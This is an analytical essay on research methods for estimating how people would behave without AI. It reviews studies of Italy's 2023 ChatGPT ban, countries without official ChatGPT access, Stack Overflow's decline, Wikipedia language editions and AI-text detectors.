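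Easter complicates any comparison between countries that April, because it fell on the 9th, just over a week after the ban began. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday in both papers, but the 2024 study includes Thursday 6 April, a public holiday in most of Spain. If Spanish programmers took that day off, activity in the comparison group would have fallen and the Italians would have looked more productive than they were. However, the results held when Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped each comparison country in turn. They also found no similar pattern when they ran the same calculation for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban. The holiday is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may have added to it.

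Bonabi and colleagues account for holidays by including each country's weekly number of working days in their model. This adjusts for the average effect of a day off, but not for people who take extra days off around it.

Their study is the best of the three for estimating the effect on programmers in general, because it measures how much people did and covers the whole ban. For inexperienced programmers, the studies differ even on the direction of the effect, so an estimate of how much code they would have written without ChatGPT could be higher or lower than what they actually wrote, depending on which study a researcher uses.

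### Did behaviour settle?

A four-week average is most useful if people had adapted to working without ChatGPT by the end of the four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues give separate ratios for each week, comparing Italian productivity with its level in the last week before the ban, after adjusting for changes in France and Portugal.

| Week of the ban | Ratio | Change | Holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 April | 0.921 | −7.9% | Run-up to Easter |
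| 8–14 April | 0.971 | −2.9% | Easter Monday |
| 15–21 April | 0.993 | −0.7% | None |
| 22–28 April | 0.926 | −7.4% | 25 April, in Italy and Portugal but not France |

The first three weeks look like a recovery that was almost complete by 21 April. If people had adapted, the ratio should then have stayed near 1, but it fell almost to its starting level. The fourth week included a national holiday on a Tuesday, and some Italians may have taken the Monday off too. Others may have postponed work because they expected ChatGPT to return.

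Chance could also produce this pattern. Each ratio has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the four ratios are equally compatible with a constant fall of about 5% and with a sharp initial disruption followed by a recovery and an unrelated dip. The data do not show that people had settled into a stable way of working without ChatGPT, and four weeks may have been too short for that.

Italian productivity was already falling relative to the other countries before the ban, which raises a further doubt. The ratio averaged about 1.04 over the first four weeks of the study and about 0.99 over the next four, a drop of nearly 5% while everyone still had ChatGPT. No single week differed from the last one by more than chance could explain, and Bonabi and colleagues take this as support for parallel trends. But the drop is almost as large as the effect they report. Using a simple average of their weekly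 ratios, productivity during the ban was 6.4% lower than in the full eight weeks before it, but only about 4% lower than in the last four.

### People who kept access

Leakage makes a ban's effect look smaller than it was, because some people counted as having lost access still have it. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs of leakage in two sources, and used data from other EU countries to estimate what the Italian figures would have been without a ban. On Google's scaled index of search interest, searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than expected on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and 20.6 points higher on average over that week. The index does not measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

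The other source was usage data from Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by nearly 10% over the week. Use of ordinary Tor entry points hardly changed. Both sources cover everyone in Italy, not just programmers, and neither shows how many former ChatGPT users regained access. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks, so people probably got around the ban more often at home than at work.

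Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by looking only at the first week, because they expected few people to have started using a VPN by then. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many had. Their estimate was larger for that week (8.7%) than for the month (6.4%), which is equally consistent with people gradually regaining access and with an initial disruption that faded. The low ratio in the fourth week doesn't fit either explanation well.

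The papers disagree about whether people could also have switched to another AI system. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) describe Claude and Google's chatbot Bard as still accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues say that no rival general-purpose chatbot was publicly available in Italy or the comparison countries. They date Bard's European release to 13 July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, both after their study period. Their account is more convincing because it gives specific dates, although people could also have used a VPN to reach services that had not yet launched in Europe.

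Bonabi's list of rivals omits Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023 using an OpenAI model. If Italians could still use it, some had a close substitute for ChatGPT throughout the ban. Researchers should check whether Bing Chat was available in Italy before treating April 2023 as a month without chatbots.

Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot remained available. It was a paid tool that at the time only completed blocks of code, and its conversational version was not generally released until December 2023. To see whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues divided projects by whether Copilot fully supported their programming languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects with supported languages and by 8.5% in those without. Bonabi and colleagues consider these results similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is within the margin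 of error, but switching would also produce a smaller fall in projects with supported languages, so the test does not rule out a modest amount of it.

### Correcting for leakage

If a researcher knew what share of former users kept access, the correction would be simple. People who kept ChatGPT contribute nothing to the observed fall, so it comes entirely from those who lost it:

fall under full removal = observed fall ÷ (1 − share who kept access)

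Nobody has measured that share. Assume, purely for illustration, that it was one third:

6.4% ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 9.6%

The result depends heavily on the share of former users assumed to have kept access. If a fifth did, the fall under full removal would be 8%, and if half did, it would be 12.8%. The correction also widens the margin of error. Assuming one-third kept access, the original range of 2% to 10% becomes roughly 3% to 16%, which doesn't include any uncertainty about the share itself.

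The formula treats people who kept access as typical users, but those who depended most on ChatGPT had the strongest reason to install a VPN. Suppose the third who kept access would have had twice as large a fall as the others if they had lost it. The observed 6.4% fall then implies a fall of 9.6% among those who lost access, and 19.2% among the rest if they had lost it too. The average fall with nobody having access would be 12.8%.

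Unlike leakage, disruption makes the estimated effect too large. Time spent looking for a VPN lowers output, even for people who find one within the hour, and the formula would scale up that loss along with the rest of the observed change. Both teams argue that leakage makes their estimates a lower bound on the true effect, but that holds only if the observed change includes little disruption and little drift specific to Italy.

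The estimates don't need a similar correction for programmers who had never used ChatGPT. The studies include these programmers because GitHub doesn't record who used ChatGPT, so the average drop is smaller than the drop among users. But an estimate for programmers in general should include them, because a full removal of ChatGPT would not have changed their own access either.

A researcher can use these figures to estimate how people in the comparison countries would have worked without ChatGPT. French and Portuguese programmers made an average of 5.38 contributions a week over the study period. If they had lost ChatGPT and reacted as the Italians did, the average would have been 5.38 × 0.936 = 5.04, or 5.38 × 0.904 = 4.86 with the one-third assumption. Both estimates are for public work on GitHub in April 2023 by people who had just lost the tool.

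### Losing access and never having had it

During the ban, Italian programmers may have been out of practice at working without ChatGPT, but they may also have kept useful techniques they had learned from it. The studies can't show which effect was larger because they have no group of Italians known never to have used ChatGPT.

The weeks after the ban provide some evidence that past access matters. If behaviour depended only on whether people had ChatGPT at the time, it should have returned to its earlier level once access was restored. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers' overall productivity in the four weeks after the ban was within 1% of its level before the ban. Novices' productivity was still 8.5% lower, though the evidence for this is borderline. The researchers suggest that the ban had a lasting effect on how novices worked. If so, even a short withdrawal can affect later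 behaviour, contrary to the stateless framework of Perdomo and colleagues.

The results for collaboration are harder to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues counted how often people reviewed others' code, reported problems and joined discussions. The total did not clearly fall during the ban, but it was 9.6% higher after the ban than before. They conclude that access to ChatGPT increases this kind of activity by that amount. But Italians had access both before and after the ban, so access alone can't explain the difference. People may have been catching up on work they had postponed, or Italian activity may have risen for some other reason.

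The ban also did not cut the Italians off from everything ChatGPT produced. Many worked on projects with people abroad and could still read and reuse code that those colleagues had written with its help. The month therefore shows how people behaved after losing direct use of ChatGPT, when they had had at most four months to get used to it. Losing access probably differs much more from never having had it for people who have used chatbots for several years, because they have had more time to learn from them and to lose practice in working alone. To get closer to the behaviour of people who never had access, a researcher needs a place where the service was unavailable from the start.

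## Using countries where the service is not offered

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it did not offer the service in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Studying people there avoids most of the problems that complicate the Italian ban. They had no access to lose, so they had not formed habits around ChatGPT and were not putting off work until it came back. Researchers can also follow them for years instead of four weeks. If the restriction kept them away from AI, their behaviour would closely resemble that of people who were never exposed. Two research teams have produced evidence on whether it did, and their results appear to conflict at first.

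### Restrictions by companies and by governments

Some restrictions come from the company that runs the service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists where people may use ChatGPT, and in June 2026 it still left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba. OpenAI may suspend the accounts of people who connect from unlisted places. It publishes no list of unsupported countries for its API, so a researcher has to identify them by elimination.

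The list also changes. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reconstructs its history from archived copies and news reports. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of Ukraine in February 2023, to Saudi Arabia that August, and to Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. A researcher therefore needs the country's status for each month of data, not just today.

Other restrictions come from governments. China has long blocked the ChatGPT app, according to GZERO Media, but developers there could still build products on OpenAI's models through the programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI ended that access in July 2024, though no government had ordered it to. Until then, people in China could encounter output from OpenAI's models in local software without opening ChatGPT.

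Official availability of an AI service in a country is a poor guide to people's exposure to AI. A company can withhold only its own products, so people may still be able to use its competitors'. A government can block many foreign services at once, but it may do so partly to help domestic companies, in which case people use a domestic chatbot instead. Microsoft estimated that Cuba and Uzbekistan had the same low share of AI users in early 2025, although OpenAI supports Uzbekistan and not Cuba.

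### Stack Overflow and its counterparts

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used Russian and Chinese forums as comparison groups to study how ChatGPT had affected Stack Overflow, the largest website where programmers answer each other's questions. They expected people to post less after ChatGPT's release because it can answer many of the same questions.

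The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four forums that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. The Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese site called Segmentfault cover similar subjects, but mainly for people in countries without official access to ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university-level and research-level mathematics. ChatGPT was a poor substitute for these two at the time; its free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

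The researchers counted the posts on each forum each week, including both questions and answers, and fitted this model:

log(posts) = forum effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0) + error

The first two terms remove permanent size differences between the forums and changes common to all five, such as the New Year holiday. β is the remaining change on Stack Overflow relative to the other four. Because the model uses logarithms, it assumes parallel trends in proportions, not in numbers of posts.

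With data from January 2022 to May 2023, they estimated β at −0.163, which is a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%. The 15% is an average over the six months after the release. The weekly estimates show a steady decline that began about eight weeks after the release, and by the end of April 2023 Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than the comparison predicted.

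Several details suggest that ChatGPT caused the decline. Among 69 programming languages and related tools, posts tended to fall more for those with more public code on GitHub, which ChatGPT handled better because its training data included code from there. The decline also went beyond simple questions. The votes that posts received hardly changed, and posts by people new to the site fell by just 8%, while posts by people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before fell by over a fifth.

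Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers were there to notice the answers. If so, ChatGPT led even programmers who never used it to post less.

These figures can also be used to estimate how much people would have posted without ChatGPT. Stack Overflow had about 60,000 posts a week before the release and about 40,000 six months later. If 40,000 is 25% below the level without ChatGPT, that level was 40,000 ÷ 0.75, or about 53,000. Assuming that posting would have stayed at its earlier level gives 60,000. Assuming that it would have kept falling at its earlier rate, by about 7,000 weekly posts each year, gives 56,500. The estimate from the comparison forums therefore implies a somewhat larger decline without ChatGPT than the earlier trend does, but the inputs are too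 rounded for the difference to mean much.

### The preprint and the journal article

The study's headline figure differs between its two versions. In the preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), the same three researchers reported a 16% fall, which is the average over six months. The abstract of the 2024 article gives 25%, which is the fall reached by the end of that period. Both versions contain both kinds of figure, and they agree on about 25% for late April 2023.

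The averages differ only slightly, at 15.6% in the preprint and 15.0% in the article. The preprint used data from January 2019 and allowed each forum its own straight-line trend, while the article's main model starts in January 2022 and has no separate trends. The preprint also transformed the counts differently, but for forums with hundreds of posts a week the result is almost the same as taking a logarithm. The estimate is more credible because two quite different ways of handling drift gave nearly the same answer.

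The Russian and Chinese forums still have weaknesses as comparisons. The invasion of Ukraine is visible in the data for 2022, and China abandoned its zero-Covid policy within days of ChatGPT's release, causing a wave of illness just as the comparison period began. Some people who post in Russian or Chinese may also live in countries where ChatGPT is available, such as Germany.

The results held when the researchers left out the Russian and Chinese forums. This makes the Stack Overflow finding more credible, but it also means that the finding does not depend on the restrictions having worked, so it is not evidence that they did. The researchers note that they could not observe how well the restrictions kept Russian and Chinese users from ChatGPT.

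### Word patterns in scientific papers

Bao and colleagues looked directly for ChatGPT use in preprints, which are scientific papers researchers post online before peer review. They used the abstracts of about 234,000 preprints from BioRxiv and MedRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and about 106,000 from arXiv, which mainly covers computer science, mathematics and physics.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. To train a classifier to detect this, the researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and asked ChatGPT to polish them, for example by making them clear or concise. They then trained four standard statistical models to tell the originals from the polished versions using the frequencies of all the words, not just the best-known ones. Each model estimates the probability that ChatGPT helped with an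 abstract, and the classifier counts the abstract as assisted if the average of the four estimates is above 50%.

On abstracts held out of training, the classifier was right about 97% of the time for biology and medicine and 94% for arXiv. It also did well on 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI. However, the test used text as ChatGPT had polished it, so the classifier may miss people who gave ChatGPT other instructions or heavily edited its output.

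The classifier also flagged some abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which must be false positives. In biology and medicine, it flagged 2.0% of these earlier abstracts from countries with access and 2.4% from those without. On arXiv, it flagged 4.5% with access and 2.8% without. The arXiv gap makes countries without access look about 1.7 percentage points less reliant on ChatGPT, compared with countries that have access, than they are.

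By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access. Bao and colleagues then adjusted for subject and month with regressions. They counted a preprint as coming from a restricted country only if none of its authors had legal access. The table gives the percentage-point difference in detected use between restricted countries and others. Positive numbers mean more use where OpenAI did not offer the service.

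| Preprints | 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | Whole period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.2 |

The researchers treat the first ten weeks as their cleanest period because ChatGPT had no major public competitor until Google announced Bard. The restrictions seem to have made no clear difference in those weeks, and later the restricted countries used ChatGPT more. The comparison within Asia tests whether high demand hid an effect of the restrictions. Scientists who don't work in English have more reason to use a chatbot, so use in China might have been even higher without the restrictions. If so, China should have fallen behind Asian countries with similar needs and full access, but it did not.

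Over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the regressions provide little evidence about Russia or Iran. The combined monthly figures for the other restricted countries were between those for China and those for countries with access.

The result for the first ten weeks on arXiv depends on how papers are assigned to countries. When Bao and colleagues classified papers by the country of the first or last author alone, use in restricted countries was lower by 2.5 or 2.9 points, and both differences were statistically significant. The restriction may have worked at first, but the difference in false positives could account for more than half of either figure, because it would produce a gap of about 1.7 points even if scientists everywhere used ChatGPT equally. Correcting for this difference would raise the arXiv gap over the whole period from 2.2 points to about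 4.

### Whether both results can be right

We can't tell from the first ten weeks whether the restrictions worked, because scientists everywhere had barely begun to use ChatGPT. In the regression for biology and medicine, the detected share in countries with access started at 2.6%, against 2.0% false positives, so real use was around half a percentage point. Even if the restriction had stopped every scientist in China from using ChatGPT, the gap would have been only about that size, well within the regression's margin of error of nearly 2 points. Stack Overflow's decline had also only just begun when this period ended.

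The decline on Stack Overflow in the spring of 2023 and the high use of ChatGPT among Chinese scientists by that summer can be reconciled if the restriction affected programmers and scientists differently. A scientist who has to publish in English gains a lot from help with the language but needs it only a few times a year, and one purchased account could serve a whole laboratory. Programmers have questions every day, and if their connection to ChatGPT is slow or unreliable, they may find it easier to ask on a forum. Bao and colleagues cite studies that show a similar pattern in digital piracy, which bans do not end but may make difficult enough to discourage casual users.

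People in restricted countries had many ways round the restriction. Within months of ChatGPT's release, they could buy approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses, or pay someone to pass on their requests. Italians turned to similar tools within days of losing access.

One difficulty with this explanation is that programmers are probably better than biologists at getting round a block. It works only if motive and frequency of use mattered more than technical skill, and neither team measured these. The forums do offer some indirect evidence. Suppose that ChatGPT had also reduced posting on the four comparison forums, by an average of 10%. The true fall on Stack Overflow would then be:

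1 − (0.75 × 0.90) = 32.5%

Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have had 40,000 ÷ 0.675, or about 59,000 posts a week, almost as many as before the release. If the comparison forums had lost much more than 10%, the same calculation would imply that Stack Overflow would have grown without ChatGPT, after six years of decline. That is unlikely, so ChatGPT probably had a fairly small effect on the comparison forums in those months. But the 10% is an average over four forums, so Segmentfault could have lost more than that and the mathematics sites less.

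On this reading, a restricted country could serve as a comparison group in early 2023 for things people do often, casually and in their own language, such as asking for help on a forum. It was useless for scientific writing in English. To see how wrong the result could be, assume that AI changes the behaviour of each user by the same amount and does not affect anyone else. Difference-in-differences then recovers this fraction of the true effect:

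(share of users in the exposed group − share in the comparison group) ÷ share in the exposed group

With 11% in countries with access and 22% in China, the fraction is −1, so the estimated effect would be the right size but in the wrong direction. A researcher estimating how often scientists would write "delve" without AI would get a rate higher than the current one and conclude that AI had made the word rarer.

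If forum users got round the restrictions as easily as scientists did, neither country was a valid comparison group, even in 2023. The estimate for Stack Overflow would then have to rely on the mathematics forums.

### China and Russia since 2023

China now has its own chatbots. Baidu, the country's main search company, released Ernie Bot to people with invitation codes in March 2023 and to the general public at the end of August. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, has since published regular counts of generative AI users. The figures below come from Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), Huanqiu, and Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The December 2024 figures are calculated from increases that CNNIC reported later.

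| Date | Users | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% |

Dividing the number of users by the percentage gives about 1.4 billion, so CNNIC's base is the whole population, including small children and people who are not online, and the share among internet users must be higher. CNNIC's figure for December 2025 is also more than twice Microsoft's estimate for the following quarter, 16.4%, which is based on limited data for China. The two methods are too different to compare the figures exactly, but a researcher can no longer assume that China is less exposed to AI than the countries OpenAI serves.

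OpenAI's restriction is still in force, but it now has little effect on whether people in China use AI. In a survey from CNNIC's June 2025 report, described in China Daily (2025), more than 90% of users put Chinese models first. By June 2026, 76% of users were asking AI to answer questions, which is what programmers used Segmentfault for. China can still help to show what ChatGPT in particular has changed, since most people there use other systems, but not how people behave without AI.

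The evidence on Russia is weaker. Microsoft's estimate of about 8% for early 2025 would make Russia one of the less exposed countries, but the estimate is also based on limited data. Russians have domestic services such as GigaChat. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their analysis past May 2023, partly because language models had become available in both Russia and China.

Russia would be a poor comparison group even if a local survey found very few users, because the war, sanctions and departure of many skilled workers since February 2022 would distort any comparison of trends. On current evidence, researchers cannot use either country to estimate how people behave without AI today.

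Records from before September 2023, when Chinese chatbots were not yet open to everyone, are still useful for studying some kinds of behaviour, but for that period the countries where OpenAI later allowed access may be better choices than China or Russia. Saudi Arabia went more than eight months without official access, and Egypt and Vietnam about eleven. The dates when access opened also allow a test that isn't possible in China or Russia. If a behaviour in Egypt began to change soon after November 2023, and did not change at the same time in countries that already had ChatGPT, the restriction had probably been keeping people from using ChatGPT. If nothing changed, many Egyptians may have been using ChatGPT all along, or they may have been slow to start once it was available. A researcher would need data on use to tell which.

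## Comparing languages and online communities

Researchers have used Russian and Chinese forums as stand-ins for countries without ChatGPT, but online communities can also be compared with each other. Wikipedia has separate editions in more than 300 languages, and the Stack Exchange network runs question-and-answer sites on subjects from parenting to computer code. Both keep dated, public records from well before 2022, so researchers can study the same community before and after ChatGPT's release without recruiting anyone. Some communities should also have had less contact with AI than others, because chatbots work badly in their language or on their subject. But the records don't show who used AI, so researchers have to infer exposure from the community's language or from the text itself, and either inference can be wrong.

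### Wikipedia in twelve languages

In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) compared twelve language editions from January 2021 to the start of January 2024. They treated six as having access to ChatGPT, and chose these to vary in number of speakers, number of articles and share of GPT-3's training data. Most first-language speakers of each of the other six languages live in a country without official access, such as Ethiopia for Amharic and Iran for Farsi. Four of those countries (Eritrea, Ethiopia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam) gained access in November 2023, shortly before the data end.

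The researchers measured engagement by page views, visitors (counted as unique devices), edits and editors. For each edition, they estimated how far each measure moved from its trend after ChatGPT's release, allowing for day of the week and time of year. The table shows the results for page views, converted to percentages.

| With access | Change in views | Without access | Change in views |
|---|---|---|---|
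| Arabic | +18.3% | Farsi | +30.3% |
| Italian | +14.8% | Vietnamese | +20.7% |
| Swedish | +10.2% | Uzbek | +20.0% |
| Urdu | +8.5% | Amharic | +15.4% |
| English | +7.5% | Tigrinya | +12.9% |
| Swahili | −8.5% | Russian | −5.6% (not significant) |

Visitor numbers followed a broadly similar pattern, but the numbers of edits and editors showed no consistent trend. Edits rose by 24% in Arabic but fell by 22% in Urdu and 71% in Uzbek, and most of the other changes were not significant. Reeves and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT caused no significant drop in engagement but may have slowed the growth in readership where it was available.

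The evidence for slower growth is weak. Views rose by an average of about 8% in the editions with access and 15% in those without, but the editions within each group differ so much that this 7-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points. An estimate for a single edition depends almost entirely on which other edition a researcher compares it with. English Wikipedia would have had 21% more views than it did if it had followed the Farsi edition's trend, but 12% fewer if it had followed the Russian edition's.

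Language is also a poor proxy for country. As with the Russian forums, some users live in countries where ChatGPT is available, and an Ethiopian student who reads the English Wikipedia counts towards an edition "with access". Reeves and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the use of VPNs. They also classify Italian as having access throughout, despite the four-week ban. Swahili speakers, who had access to ChatGPT but found it less useful in their language, may have had less exposure than Iranians who got round the restriction.

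National events also complicate the comparison, and Reeves and colleagues could not adjust for them. Iran had mass protests and severe internet restrictions in the autumn of 2022, just before the comparison begins, so some of the 30% rise in Farsi page views may come from people getting back online.

### AI-favoured words on 170 forums

Page views can't show whether AI wrote any of the text. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) looked for signs of AI writing in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated every estimate. Like the classifier for scientific preprints, the method relies on words that language models overuse, but it measures how common they are across a whole site instead of judging individual texts. Liu took the 56 words, including "crucial",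 "ensure" and "furthermore", from earlier studies, mostly of scientific writing, before reading any Stack Exchange text.

From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than their trend from 2019 to 2022 predicted. Any group of words can drift over a few years, so Liu built 1,000 control lists to test how unusual this rise was. Each control list replaced every word on the original list with a random ordinary word that was about equally common before ChatGPT. The control lists ended at most about 7% above their own trends, and few ended more than 9% below.

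The control lists serve as a comparison group, showing how much vocabulary changes anyway. They match the original list only on frequency, so a general shift towards formal writing could still have raised the AI-favoured words more than the control words. To check this, Liu tracked other formal words, such as "however" and "significant". These ended slightly below trend when every site counted equally, but the connecting words among them rose by up to 10% when larger sites counted for more.

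The rise varied widely between sites. Of the 15 site characteristics Liu tested, the best predictor was how often people had edited answers within 30 days of posting them, measured before ChatGPT's release. Relative to the matched controls, the AI-favoured words rose by about 29% on the least edited third of sites, about 8% on the middle third and not at all on the most edited third. Liu had not planned to test editing, and testing 15 characteristics can turn up a pattern by chance. But the result survived a correction for the number of tests, and editing did not predict any such change in an earlier period without ChatGPT.

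An unchanged vocabulary does not prove that the most edited sites, such as Skeptics and Role-playing Games, are free of AI text, so they may not be a good comparison group. The word list comes mainly from scientific papers and may not work well for forums. "Delve", the best-known word on it, did not become more common on Stack Exchange.

A small amount of AI text can also disappear in ordinary drift. Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained at least one word from the list. Suppose that 20% of AI-written answers contain one, and that AI writes 2% of all answers. The new share is then:

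(0.98 × 5.6%) + (0.02 × 20%) = 5.9%

That is a rise of about 5%, which is within the range of the control lists. The method would also miss someone who gets an answer from a chatbot and rewords it. It could also wrongly attribute a person's own words to a chatbot, because people can pick up AI-favoured words and use them when they write or speak.

Liu offers several explanations for the link with editing. The link depends mainly on people revising their own answers, and such people may have less use for a chatbot. The least edited sites are mostly small forums about products and technology, where AI answers may have been more useful and more tolerated. Heavily edited sites may have deleted more AI answers, although the available evidence on deletions suggests the opposite. The pattern was stronger among answers that nobody had edited, so editors removing telltale AI words can't fully explain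 it.

The data can't show what bans on AI answers achieved either. Stack Overflow banned them on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, and moderators of many other Stack Exchange sites announced similar rules over the following weeks. Liu has no record of which sites adopted a rule or when, and no set of sites known to have had no rule. The most edited sites may have enforced their rules better, or the rules may have made no difference anywhere.

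### The decline of Stack Overflow

Even a community that keeps AI text out can change because its members use AI elsewhere. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2.27 million Stack Overflow questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. By the end, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, comparing Stack Overflow with other forums, had estimated a fall of about 25% after the first five months.

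Han and colleagues used an interrupted time series with no outside comparison group. They fitted a trend to the two years before ChatGPT's release, extended it over the next three and measured how far the number of questions departed from it. An 80% fall is far too large to be ordinary drift, but the exact figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued for three years. Any fall in questions after 2022 that had another cause, such as a slump in hiring programmers, would also count as an effect of AI.

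The kinds of question changed as well. The researchers used a language model to sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty, after checking it against human ratings. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. These are shares of a much smaller total. If Python questions also fell by 80%, and the mix would otherwise have stayed the same, the numbers left relative to the old trend are:

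- basic questions: 0.20 × 6.7 ÷ 33.5 = 0.04, a fall of 96%
- advanced questions: 0.20 × 53.8 ÷ 15 = 0.72, a fall of 28%

So people probably posted fewer advanced questions too. Anyone who treated the site's current questions as typical of programmers' problems would greatly underestimate how often programmers need help with basics.

Rare programming languages are a doubtful comparison group within the site, even though chatbots had less material to learn them from. Questions tended to fall less for languages that had fewer to begin with, but they fell for all 30 languages, and a language's earlier volume explained only 23% of the variation. If AI cut Python questions by 85% and Fortran questions by 50% (invented figures), a researcher who used Fortran as an unexposed comparison would estimate the fall in Python questions as 1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.50) = 70%, and would put the number of Python questions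 without AI at half its true level.

Han and colleagues treat posts made after Stack Overflow's ban as human writing, though they note that moderators could not enforce the ban perfectly. This assumption is risky because Liu found that AI-favoured words became more common across the rest of the network while many of its sites were announcing similar bans.

### Machine translation in small languages

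Languages that chatbots handle badly pose a different problem. Their speakers may seldom use chatbots, but machines may have written much of the online text in those languages.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, gathered 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and grouped those that were translations of one another. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten with the least. Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages also scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than those that appeared in only two. The researchers conclude that machines translated most of them. Many seem to come from low-quality English articles translated in bulk, probably to earn advertising revenue.

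They also conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of everything online in the smaller languages. This is partly an inference, because they had no total sentence count for the study's 36 smallest languages and could not calculate the share there.

The web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Old records in a small language may therefore already contain a lot of machine-translated text, so the release date is the wrong cut-off for them. Difference-in differences probably won't cancel out this text, because its effect on the measure would have to stay the same, and translation tools have since improved and added languages. Thompson and colleagues do not expect their findings to apply to languages that translation systems did not support, but they could start to apply to a language once a system adds it.

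In September 2025, a Wikimedia committee decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia, for reasons reprinted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the site in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation systems had produced some of the nonsense, and newer tools such as Google Translate had added more. Hardly any Greenlanders wrote this text, so a survey of AI use in Greenland would not have measured how it was produced.

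Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*). The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained machine-translated passages. These are rough estimates, but an edition would be unusable as a sample of human writing even if only 20% of its articles were uncorrected machine translations.

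Machine-made text can also enter a language with the community's agreement. The National Library of Wales describes, in *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*, adding about 1,000 AI-made texts to the Welsh Wikipedia after its editors approved the plan. Almost all the texts needed small corrections. Such checking protects readers but makes the text harder to recognise as machine-made.

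### Detectors outside English

Several studies have used AI detectors to compare languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages with a reasonable amount of text contained some AI-written or AI-edited material. The share was higher in English than in other languages. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found a similar pattern. Their detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones.

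Detectors can cause part of such a gap. Visokay and colleagues tested one detector, Binoculars, on texts known to be AI-written and found that it caught only 15% of the non-English ones. They therefore used a different detector for other languages and corrected for its errors using labelled texts and pre-2022 web pages. This makes their finding more reliable, but the labelled texts cover only nine languages, so the finding is weak evidence about any particular small language.

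Translation can also hide AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 translated 300 English articles into twelve languages. In every language except Japanese, the detector missed a significant amount of the AI use it had found in the originals. It still flagged AI more often in American newspapers' non-English articles than in their English ones, the opposite of the pattern on the web as a whole. Writing in a language other than English is therefore not in itself a sign of low exposure to AI.

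### Checks before treating a community as unexposed

The easiest check is to find out who produces the text. A researcher needs to know roughly how many active contributors there are, where they live, which other languages they use and how much of the content comes from bots or bulk translation. This check alone would have ruled out the Greenlandic Wikipedia. The next step is to ask contributors whether they use AI and what they use it for. Neither Liu nor Reeves and colleagues had such data, which is why their results are hard to interpret.

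The text itself needs a detector tested on writing of the same kind, in the same language. Its raw count then has to be corrected for both kinds of error:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

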